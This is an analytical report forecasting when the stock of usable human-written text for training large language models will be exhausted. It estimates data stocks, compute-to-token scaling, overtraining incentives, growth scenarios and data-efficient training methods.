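A worldwide total can hide a shortage in one language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites W3Techs figures showing that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half. If the same share of 102 trillion usable tokens is in Chinese, there are about 1.3 trillion Chinese tokens. That would be enough to train a 65-billion-parameter model compute-optimally in one pass, and a model of that size is small by current standards.

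The calculation is rough because W3Techs counts websites, not tokens. It also reflects access more than how much people write in Chinese. Much of that writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with outside developers. Chinese publishers have also begun to prohibit AI training. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and finance.

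The shortage of Chinese text limits what a model can learn about Chinese usage, institutions and local knowledge, but not the total size of Chinese developers' datasets, because they can still train on English and other languages. Smaller languages have far less text. The collection by Oepen and colleagues has 658 billion tokens of Spanish, 73 billion of Finnish and 3.2 billion of Basque.

English makes up 55% of the tokens in that collection and about 45% of Common Crawl's pages, but Villalobos and colleagues cite another survey in which it is only 20% of web content. If half the stock is English, a developer who wanted only English would run out of data about nine and a half months before one who could use every language equally well. If Google and Common Crawl both underrepresent the non-English web, though, the raw stock could be up to 2.25 times as large as estimated.

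### Private text, images and scientific data

The largest unused sources of text are private. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl omits pages that require a login, including much of social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and instant messages each contain around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens.

The platform figure is very rough. Facebook's users write about 10 trillion tokens of posts and comments a year, or 100 trillion over the past decade. The researchers divided the ten-year total by Facebook's 3.6% share of web traffic and estimated about 3,000 trillion tokens for all platforms. Starting from Reddit instead gives 140 trillion. They averaged four such estimates, but the twentyfold spread suggests that traffic is a poor guide to how much text a platform contains.

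The estimate for messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020, with an average of 5.66 words each. It converts 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens by multiplying by the paper's ratio of 0.8 words per token instead of dividing by it. The correct figure is about 7 tokens, which raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. Email could add 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of messages are unique, but that proportion is a guess.

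Access to private text matters more than these errors. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and invite legal challenges, and their quality is probably lower than that of web pages. Private text is also split among companies, so no single training run could use it all. A forecast for the industry should therefore exclude it, though a forecast for one platform owner could include posts on its platform. For Meta, using 10% to 40% of Facebook's 100 trillion tokens would add 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by one to five months.

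There is no good way to convert images into text tokens, which is necessary for counting them alongside text. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens, the geometric mean of two extremes. An earlier study had found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image-processing models often represent one with hundreds. Using these extremes instead would change their estimate of the image stock from 300 trillion token-equivalents to 30 trillion or 3,000 trillion. More fundamentally, the forecast requires an estimate of how much text an image could replace in training, and neither extreme measures that.

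The video estimate counts every second of footage as 30 tokens. People upload about 1 trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years of uploads would give 300 trillion token-equivalents. The paper gives 100 trillion, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. Speech is easier to count. Talking at 160 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so a decade of YouTube uploads would contain at most 33 trillion tokens of speech, assuming someone talks throughout every video.

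Scientific measurements are the largest category by volume. Astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes a year, which Villalobos and colleagues equate to a stock of about 10^18 tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text or video. But this data is noisy and highly repetitive, and they considered it unclear how much it would help a language model. It may be valuable for models of proteins or galaxies, but there is no basis yet for counting it as a substitute for human writing.

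### Recommended ranges

The table gives values for a forecast of text-trained models across the industry. The range for distinct usable web text is a 90% interval that combines the uncertainties in the raw stock and the usable share, assuming they are independent. Its lower end is only slightly above the 24 trillion tokens that Essential-Web already contains, so a much smaller stock is implausible.

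| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Raw text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Usable share | 20% | 10% to 40%, higher for longer training runs |
| Distinct usable web text | 100 trillion tokens | 30 trillion to 400 trillion |
| PDFs, books and papers | 5 trillion tokens | 3 trillion to 14 trillion |
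| Yearly change in the human stock | 0% | −10% (fresh crawls only) to +6% |
| English share of web text | 50% | 20% to 60% |
| Closed platforms and messages | 0 | up to 40 trillion tokens for a platform's owner |
| Speech in online video | 0 | up to 13 trillion usable tokens |
| Images and scientific measurements | 0 | no reliable conversion |

If web text is tripled to account for repeated passes and demand follows the baseline, the central value leaves the exhaustion date at September 2027. The range runs from May 2026, which has already passed, to April 2029. A better count of web pages would narrow this range the most, because the page count contributes more uncertainty than the usable share and far more than PDFs, blocked crawlers or AI-written text.

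## Projecting how much data developers will want

The exhaustion dates so far assume that the largest training set grows 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues fitted that rate to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold. If the stock and the starting point stay the same, exhaustion comes in early 2029 at the low end of that interval and at the start of 2027 at the high end. To work out what happens when developers buy fewer chips or use them differently, a forecaster needs a projection built from the causes of demand, which a trend line leaves out.

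### Disclosed training sets since 2024

The Chinese developer DeepSeek still publishes the size of its training sets. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller, V4-Flash. V4-Flash's successor used 45 trillion tokens of text and images combined, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The table compares these figures with the earlier ones and with the 2.4-fold trend from Llama 3.

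| Model | Date | Tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 150 trillion | 48 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 100 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45 trillion | 124 trillion |

Whether growth has fallen below the trend depends on how much weight to give gpt-oss-120b, an uncertain entry. If it is counted, the record grew tenfold in sixteen months. Otherwise, growth has been well below the trend. The record tripled in the two years and five months from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or 1.6-fold a year, and has grown only 1.2-fold a year since Qwen3.

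DeepSeek's figures are also a poor guide to the largest training sets, because its models are small by frontier standards. V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K3 is a larger open model, but its developer, Moonshot, has not said how many tokens it used, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If Moonshot used the same ratio of tokens to parameters as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, it would have trained Kimi K3 on 57 to 70 trillion tokens, depending on which parameters one counts. That is still well below the trend of about 108 trillion for July 2026.

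The 2.4-fold rate fit well up to 2025. Later disclosures neither confirm it nor rule it out for the developers with the most compute.

### From compute to tokens

The 2024 compute projection assumed 20 tokens per parameter and spent the whole training budget on pretraining. Both assumptions can become variables:

D = √(ρ × f × C / 6)

C is the compute of the largest training run, f is the fraction of that compute used for pretraining, and ρ is the number of tokens per parameter. Setting f = 1 and ρ = 20 gives the 2024 formula.

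Demand is proportional to the square root of the product of C, f and ρ, so its log growth rate is half the sum of theirs. A sustained rise in tokens per parameter therefore speeds up demand growth as much as an equal rise in compute would, and a shift of compute away from pretraining slows it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large models released in 2026 do not use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and activates about 16 per token, so it uses about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters on each one.

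"Tokens per parameter" is ambiguous for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 21 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, about the standard ratio for a compute-optimal model, but 673 counting only active ones.

Compute should be converted into data using the active parameter count, because training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. By that calculation, training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For that much compute, the 2024 formula predicts 5.7 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used.

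The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher for these models. Inactive parameters add almost no compute per token but still store what the model learns, so a developer gets more from a fixed compute budget by training on more tokens with fewer active parameters. Nobody has published a standard value to replace 20. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who estimates the size of frontier models from prices and hardware, guesses at one in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. For a model with eight times as many total as active parameters, Nesov had assumed 120 tokens per active parameter and now leans towards 60.

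Current models are often sparser than that. The multiple is 10 for Nvidia's model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), 27 for Kimi K3 and 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the optimal ratio keeps rising with sparsity, some of V4-Pro's 673 is optimal for its design and the rest is overtraining, but there is no good way yet to separate the two.

The effect on the exhaustion date depends on whether the change continues. Going from 20 to 120 tokens per active parameter multiplies the training set by √6, or 2.4, which is one year of growth at the historical rate. Developers who have already made the switch will not repeat that increase unless they make their models even sparser.

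### How much text 10^26 operations need

Outsiders have usually had to guess how much compute was used to train closed models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outside estimates had generally been too high.

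At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP trains a model on

√(20 × 10^26 / 6) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

With five times as many tokens per parameter, the figure is 41 trillion tokens. Both figures are far below an effective stock of 300 trillion. To use the whole stock, a developer would need 270 times as much compute in the first case and 54 times as much in the second. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would take about three and a half years in the first case and two and a half in the second.

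However, the result is sensitive to the ratio, as the table shows. Every row assumes the same amount of compute, all spent on pretraining.

| Tokens per active parameter | Source of the ratio | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 913 billion | 18 trillion |
| 60 | Nesov's lower guess | 527 billion | 32 trillion |
| 100 | five times Chinchilla | 408 billion | 41 trillion |
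| 120 | Nesov's higher guess | 373 billion | 45 trillion |
| 673 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 157 billion | 106 trillion |
| 2,813 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77 billion | 217 trillion |

(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash activates only 8 billion parameters while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. The last row uses 16 billion, because in training the model has to predict every token.)

A run of 10^26 FLOP would have to use 5,400 tokens per active parameter to exhaust the stock. No model in the table comes close to that ratio, but at the last model's ratio the run would use almost three-quarters of the stock. The comfortable margin in the Claude example therefore depends on Anthropic training its large models with far fewer tokens per parameter than DeepSeek, and Anthropic has not published its ratio.

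The example also assumes that people wrote all the tokens. If a quarter of the 41 trillion were synthetic, the run would need only 31 trillion tokens of human text. The 41 trillion, like the 300 trillion, counts repeated passes, so a developer who trained on the same text three times would need about 14 trillion distinct tokens, out of roughly 100 trillion available.

The disclosure says "most", which allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which would mean 77 trillion tokens at 120 tokens per active parameter. However, backslashN points to a clarification from McCandlish that the 10^26 covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the part that consumed text was smaller than the total.

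### The share of compute that goes to pretraining

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. The model writes most of the material for this stage itself, so a given amount of compute there consumes much less human text. (How far such practice can replace human text is a separate question.)

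The published loss figures suggest that this stage produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's pretraining losses on a private test set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

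Capabilities still rose during the plateau. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the scores that Kaplan compared with the losses, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, both with a loss of about 0.904, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. The reasoning models o1 and o3 got their advantage from training that barely changed the pretraining loss.

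The three-year plateau in loss shows that most of the improvement in OpenAI's models did not come from pretraining. OpenAI's training sets may still have grown during that time, because a developer can hold the loss constant by training a smaller model on more text.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so f has to be an assumption. It has only a modest effect on the projection because training set size scales with the square root of f. If compute grows fivefold a year, a drop in the pretraining share from 90% to 50% shrinks the training set by a quarter and delays exhaustion by a little over four months. A share that kept falling by a fifth every year would matter more, because it would cut the growth of demand from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold a year.

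The share could also rise again. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Better methods may explain much of that fall without any extra text, but a company that has found pretraining profitable again has a reason to spend more on it.

### Why developers overtrain

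The savings from overtraining come after training, when every token a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues modelled the resulting choice in 2024. A developer picks the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and a price P per token to maximise profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens customers buy. Each one brings in P and costs 2N in compute, and the developer also pays 6ND for training. (Prices are in units of compute, so that everything can be added up.) Training and serving share one compute budget C₀:

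6ND + 2NI = C₀

A larger model therefore hurts twice, since it uses up more of the budget in training and leaves room to serve fewer tokens. Demand depends on quality and price:

I = I₀ × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^(−r) × P^(−h)

The first bracket, taken from the Chinchilla formula, is the part of the loss that training can remove. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h measures how strongly they respond to price. I₀ sets the overall size of the market.

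Developers have more reason to train smaller models on more text when customers are more sensitive to price, which means a higher h. Suppose the price stays a fixed multiple of the running cost, and a developer halves a model's size while keeping its quality constant by training on more text. The price then halves too. With h = 1.1, customers buy a little over twice as many tokens and revenue rises by only 7%, which gives the developer little reason to shrink the model. With h = 2, they buy four times as many and revenue doubles.

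The exponent r has a lower limit because profit should rise with training compute, or developers would have no reason to scale up. The researchers assumed that the removable loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, which requires r to be above about 7. (The corrected Chinchilla constants give a power of −0.18 and a limit nearer 5.6.) They solved the problem for three pairs of values of r and h. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy was close to compute-optimal. Raising h to 2 gave about five times as many tokens per parameter. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increased with compute and reached about a hundredfold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

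The range is so wide because nobody has measured r or h. Still, fivefold overtraining is a sensible middle value. Under the loss formula, raising a dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP from 20 to 100 tokens per parameter makes it 2.2 times cheaper to run, but increases the removable loss by 5%, as much as losing a quarter of the training compute would. A hundredfold increase in the ratio makes the model ten times cheaper to run, but is equivalent to losing five-sixths of the training compute. That can be worthwhile for a small, heavily used model but not for a flagship. Meta's choices for Llama 3 fit this pattern. The 8-billion-parameter version had nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, and the 70-billion-parameter version had about ten times.

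DeepSeek's newest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro, but its base version performs about as well on knowledge, reasoning and coding after training on 36% more tokens. The architecture and the quality of the data also improved, so the additional tokens account for only part of the gain.

The profit model measures quality as the inverse of the removable loss. This measure is out of date, because the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 show that customers can get a much better model at a higher loss. However, reasoning models generate many more tokens for each answer, which makes a low running cost more valuable and so still favours overtraining.

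### What overtraining does to the date

At fixed compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of k multiplies the training set by √k, not k, and divides the number of parameters by √k. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If D goes up by some factor, N has to come down by the same factor, so D/N goes up by the square of that factor.

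Fivefold overtraining requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. One year of fivefold compute growth increases text use by the same factor, so exhaustion comes one year earlier. If text use instead grows at the historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, exhaustion comes eleven months earlier. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much text, which brings exhaustion forward by 2.6 years at the historical rate and 2.9 years at the 2.2-fold rate.

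In their full projection, Villalobos and colleagues likewise found that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock about a year sooner. Hundredfold overtraining would have used it up by 2025. That date has passed, and the disclosed training sets are still well short of 300 trillion tokens, so the largest models have evidently not been overtrained that much.

Overtraining can also determine which input runs out first. A compute-optimal developer with 10^27 FLOP and 100 trillion tokens available would run out of compute after training on 58 trillion tokens. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, using the same compute would take 129 trillion tokens, so the developer would run out of text first.

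### Whether compute will keep growing fivefold a year

If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure makes that look too high, at least for Anthropic. Nesov now expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an earlier estimate of 6 × 10^27. These are one person's inferences, and OpenAI, Google and xAI may have trained larger models than outsiders know about.

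The supply of chips gives a firmer reason to expect a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't go on for long. If the three hold a quarter of the total, taking all of it would give them four times as much, less than one year's growth at the fivefold rate. After that, their total compute can grow only as fast as the world builds chips, though their largest training run could grow faster if they devoted more of their compute to it. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

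Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens from deployed models was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A developer short of serving capacity may put off a large training run, but it also has more reason to train a small model on more text. The shortage could therefore raise or lower demand for data.

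Safety policy has also begun to affect demand for data. Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either date, but even if the delay is real, it pushes projected demand back by only about six weeks. Pachocki has proposed a shared limit on pretraining loss, which could affect demand much more because it would restrict the stage that consumes text. Kaplan has warned that developers might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning.

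However, developers are still building very large data centres. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), and its analysis of the trend extends to 2028. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, training sets will grow 1.8-fold a year. That is slower than either of the 2024 projections, but clearly faster than the growth developers have disclosed since Qwen3.

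Better training methods make all of these projections less certain, because a developer who can get the same result with less compute may either use less or train a better model with the same amount.

### Slow, central and fast paths

The three paths below start in December 2026 and run until the training set reaches 300 trillion tokens. They count all tokens processed and assume, for now, that all come from human text.

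| Path | Training set now | Growth of compute | Growth of training set | Reaches 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 45 trillion | 2-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | mid-2032 |
| Central | 71 trillion | 3.3-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | May 2029 |
| Fast | 150 trillion | 5-fold a year | 2.2-fold a year | October 2027 |

The slow path starts from the 45 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is also how many a 10^26 FLOP training run would use at 120 tokens per active parameter. On this path, compute only doubles each year because the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the available chips.

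In the central path, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4, and compute then grows with the largest data centres. Half of the compute goes to pretraining, at 120 tokens per active parameter, though this even split is a guess.

The fast path assumes that the 150 trillion token figure for gpt-oss-120b is accurate and that compute returns to its fivefold trend. This does not require an extreme ratio of tokens to active parameters. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use 150 trillion tokens at a ratio of 270 if all its compute went to pretraining, or 540 if half did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio is higher than both.

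The trend from Llama 3 also gives about 150 trillion tokens for December 2026, so the old baseline, which has data running out in September 2027, is now close to the fast path. On the central path, data runs out twenty months later. The weakest input to the central path is the size of the largest training run, because Grok 4 is almost a year and a half old and closed developers could have used far more compute since then. If one of them has already trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the central date is fourteen months earlier, in early 2028.

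## Getting more from a fixed body of text

A developer with more compute than it needs for its fresh text can use the surplus to train for more passes over the same text, build a larger model, or train several models and average their predictions. In the timing rule, getting more value from a fixed stock of text has the same effect as finding more text. The baseline of 300 trillion tokens already includes one such gain, a threefold increase for repeated passes.

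### The 2023 repetition law

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much repeated text is worth. They assumed that each pass adds less than the one before, with the value falling exponentially. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the law as

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in a single pass. The decay constant R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Early repeats count almost as much as fresh text, but D_eff can never exceed U × (1 + R*), no matter how many times the text is repeated.

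Based on this work, Villalobos and colleagues put the maximum gain at between 3 and 15 times, which corresponds to decay constants of 2 and 14. The table shows the gain from different numbers of passes at each decay constant.

| Passes | Value if the ceiling is 3 | Value if the ceiling is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
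| 64 | 3.0 | 14.8 |

Getting close to a fifteenfold gain takes about 64 passes. Villalobos and colleagues considered that too inefficient because developers typically trained for one to four passes, so they cut the upper value for the gain to 5. Even with the higher ceiling, a fivefold gain takes five to six passes.

In this formula, the benefit of an extra pass over the same text can fall to zero but not below it. Real models get worse if they train on the same text for too long, but when Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula, they left out most of the runs in which this happened.

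### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. The experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text from DCLM. The models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas a compute-optimal model for that much text has 10 million.

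The first experiments used the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the number of passes tuned for each model size. Both steps eventually led to overfitting. Too many passes made a 300-million-parameter model worse at predicting new text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this recipe was 3.75.

Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it that way. This is a form of regularisation, which means any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training data. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. The best values in this experiment ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With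 these values and 8 to 16 passes, every increase in model size lowered the loss, which followed the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The constant, 3.43, is the curve's asymptote, the loss it approaches as the model grows without limit. Kim and colleagues compared recipes by their asymptotes because, with enough compute, the recipe with the lower asymptote eventually wins. But an asymptote is an extrapolation, and this one comes from a curve with three constants fitted to four model sizes. Different random seeds moved it by at most 0.02.

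Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, lowered the limit further. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This may be because, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested in 2023, a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each give the right answer, while separately trained models learn different ones. The best ensembles used more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single models, so each member overfitted a little more. The estimated loss would be 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

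To express these losses as amounts of data, Kim and colleagues ran the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and calculated how much text it would need to match each result. At its limit, strong weight decay was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much text, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times. The figures for models they actually trained are lower but more reliable. The single model with 1.4 billion parameters was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models to having 3.75 times as much. These gains are in addition to those from repetition, because the standard recipe already repeated the text as often as was useful.

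An ensemble is expensive to run, since every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of that cost by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained without distillation. The new model was therefore an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of its gain. Distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size also helped, lowering the loss to about 3.43. (The generated text is synthetic data, but no human text beyond the original 200 million tokens went into it.)

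The improvements carried over to benchmarks, where the best ensemble scored on average about 9% higher than the best standard model across three sets of science and everyday-reasoning questions.

The largest reported saving in data came from continued training on mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. With the settings from earlier work, its average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6%. Smaller batches, which let the model update its parameters more often, raised the score to 34.5%, and repeated passes over the same text raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight models scored 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for the original settings with 73 billion tokens.

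Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The comparison favors their method, though, because the run on 73 billion tokens did not use the smaller batches that had added almost four points on the small dataset. Llama had also been trained on a huge amount of general text beforehand, so the result provides little evidence about training a model from scratch.

### Laws that separate new text from repeated text

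Research from 2026 supplies formulas in which repetition can do harm. Bryant and Liu propose the following, with U for distinct tokens and D for all tokens processed:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, as in the Chinchilla formula. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is the natural logarithm of that number, or 10.8. The loss always lies between these two values, and h determines where.

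The three terms of h represent different weaknesses:

- Undercapacity, a/N^α, shrinks as the model grows.
- Undertraining, b/D^β, shrinks with every token the model processes, whether new or repeated.
- Overfitting, c × N^γ/U^δ, grows with the model and shrinks only when there is more distinct text.

Extra passes can therefore eliminate undertraining, but the overfitting term remains however long training continues.

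Bryant and Liu tested the formula by fitting it to the runs that used less compute or were smaller in nine collections of experiments, then predicting the results of the rest. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. For the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues that used the most distinct text, its typical error was 4.6%, compared with 6.9% for the 2023 law and 10.9% for Chinchilla.

Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

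L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The data penalty counts repeated tokens as new, but each repeat adds an overfitting penalty, which is larger for large models and small datasets. P measures how strongly a training recipe overfits. The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, on up to 6 billion distinct tokens and for up to 16 passes. A more flexible version of the formula, in which each extra pass does more harm than the last, fit even better.

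*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes a third law, SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In SoftQ, a shortage of text reduces a large model's performance more than a small one's, because the small model could not have used the extra text. Chinchilla predicts the same reduction for both. SoftQ's constant ρ controls how abruptly the limiting factor shifts from model size to data. When the researchers fitted several laws to runs on 100 million to 300 million tokens and predicted the results for 400 million, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla.

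The three laws describe different quantities, which is why they appear to disagree about when more training or a larger model does harm. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end of training, so excess passes raise the recorded loss. Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss at any point in training, as if the developer had stopped there, so only the model's size can do harm. SoftQ describes models whose passes, learning rate and weight decay the researchers tuned separately for each combination of model size and data. With that much tuning, performance kept improving as models got larger.

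In practice, the laws lead developers to divide compute differently between parameters and passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that was optimal under each law for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
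| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The 2023 law favours smaller models and more passes because of an error in how Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it. They took their Chinchilla constants from other researchers' runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass results. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to Muennighoff's own runs, they explained 99% of the variation, and the apparent limit on the value of extra parameters almost disappeared.

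The formula by Lovelace and colleagues also helps explain why strong weight decay works. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. But the higher setting made models worse when they saw each token only once, so it helps only when a developer has far more compute than text. It began to help at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million distinct tokens and about 10^19 FLOP with 500 million, which is 130 to 170 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text.

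### Diffusion language models

Standard language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because different tokens are hidden each time, every pass over a document gives the model a new prediction task. In 2025, Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. each reported that diffusion models outperformed standard ones when both trained repeatedly on limited data.

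Those comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the test with stronger settings, using models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens.

| Weight decay | Standard model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay eliminated the diffusion model's advantage. The figure for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its loss, so this result doesn't show that the standard model is better. Gao and colleagues had similarly found in 2025, using a 600-million-parameter model, that either stronger regularisation or randomly hidden input was enough to make a standard model competitive. Most of the reported saving therefore came from poor regularisation in the standard models, and a forecaster should not count diffusion as a separate gain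 on top of strong weight decay.

Hiding tokens seems to help a little on its own. The same researchers trained standard left-to-right models on both the original text and a copy with random gaps. Used on top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimated was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method requires two forward passes for each batch, and it helped the smallest models least. Its most striking benchmark result, a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is weak evidence because guessing would give 50%.

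More independent tests may come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a public benchmark that Q Labs set up in 2026. It ranks training methods by their loss on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The benchmark can show which methods replicate, but it is too small to show whether they work on trillions of tokens.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The largest dataset that Kim and colleagues used had 1.6 billion tokens, and the usable stock of web text is more than 60,000 times larger. To judge whether their gains would hold at larger scales, they fitted a curve of the form E + A/U^α to the results of each recipe. Across the recipes, α was between 0.23 and 0.24, and E was between 1.89 and 1.96. If α and E were exactly the same for every recipe, the proportion of data each recipe saves would be the same at every scale.

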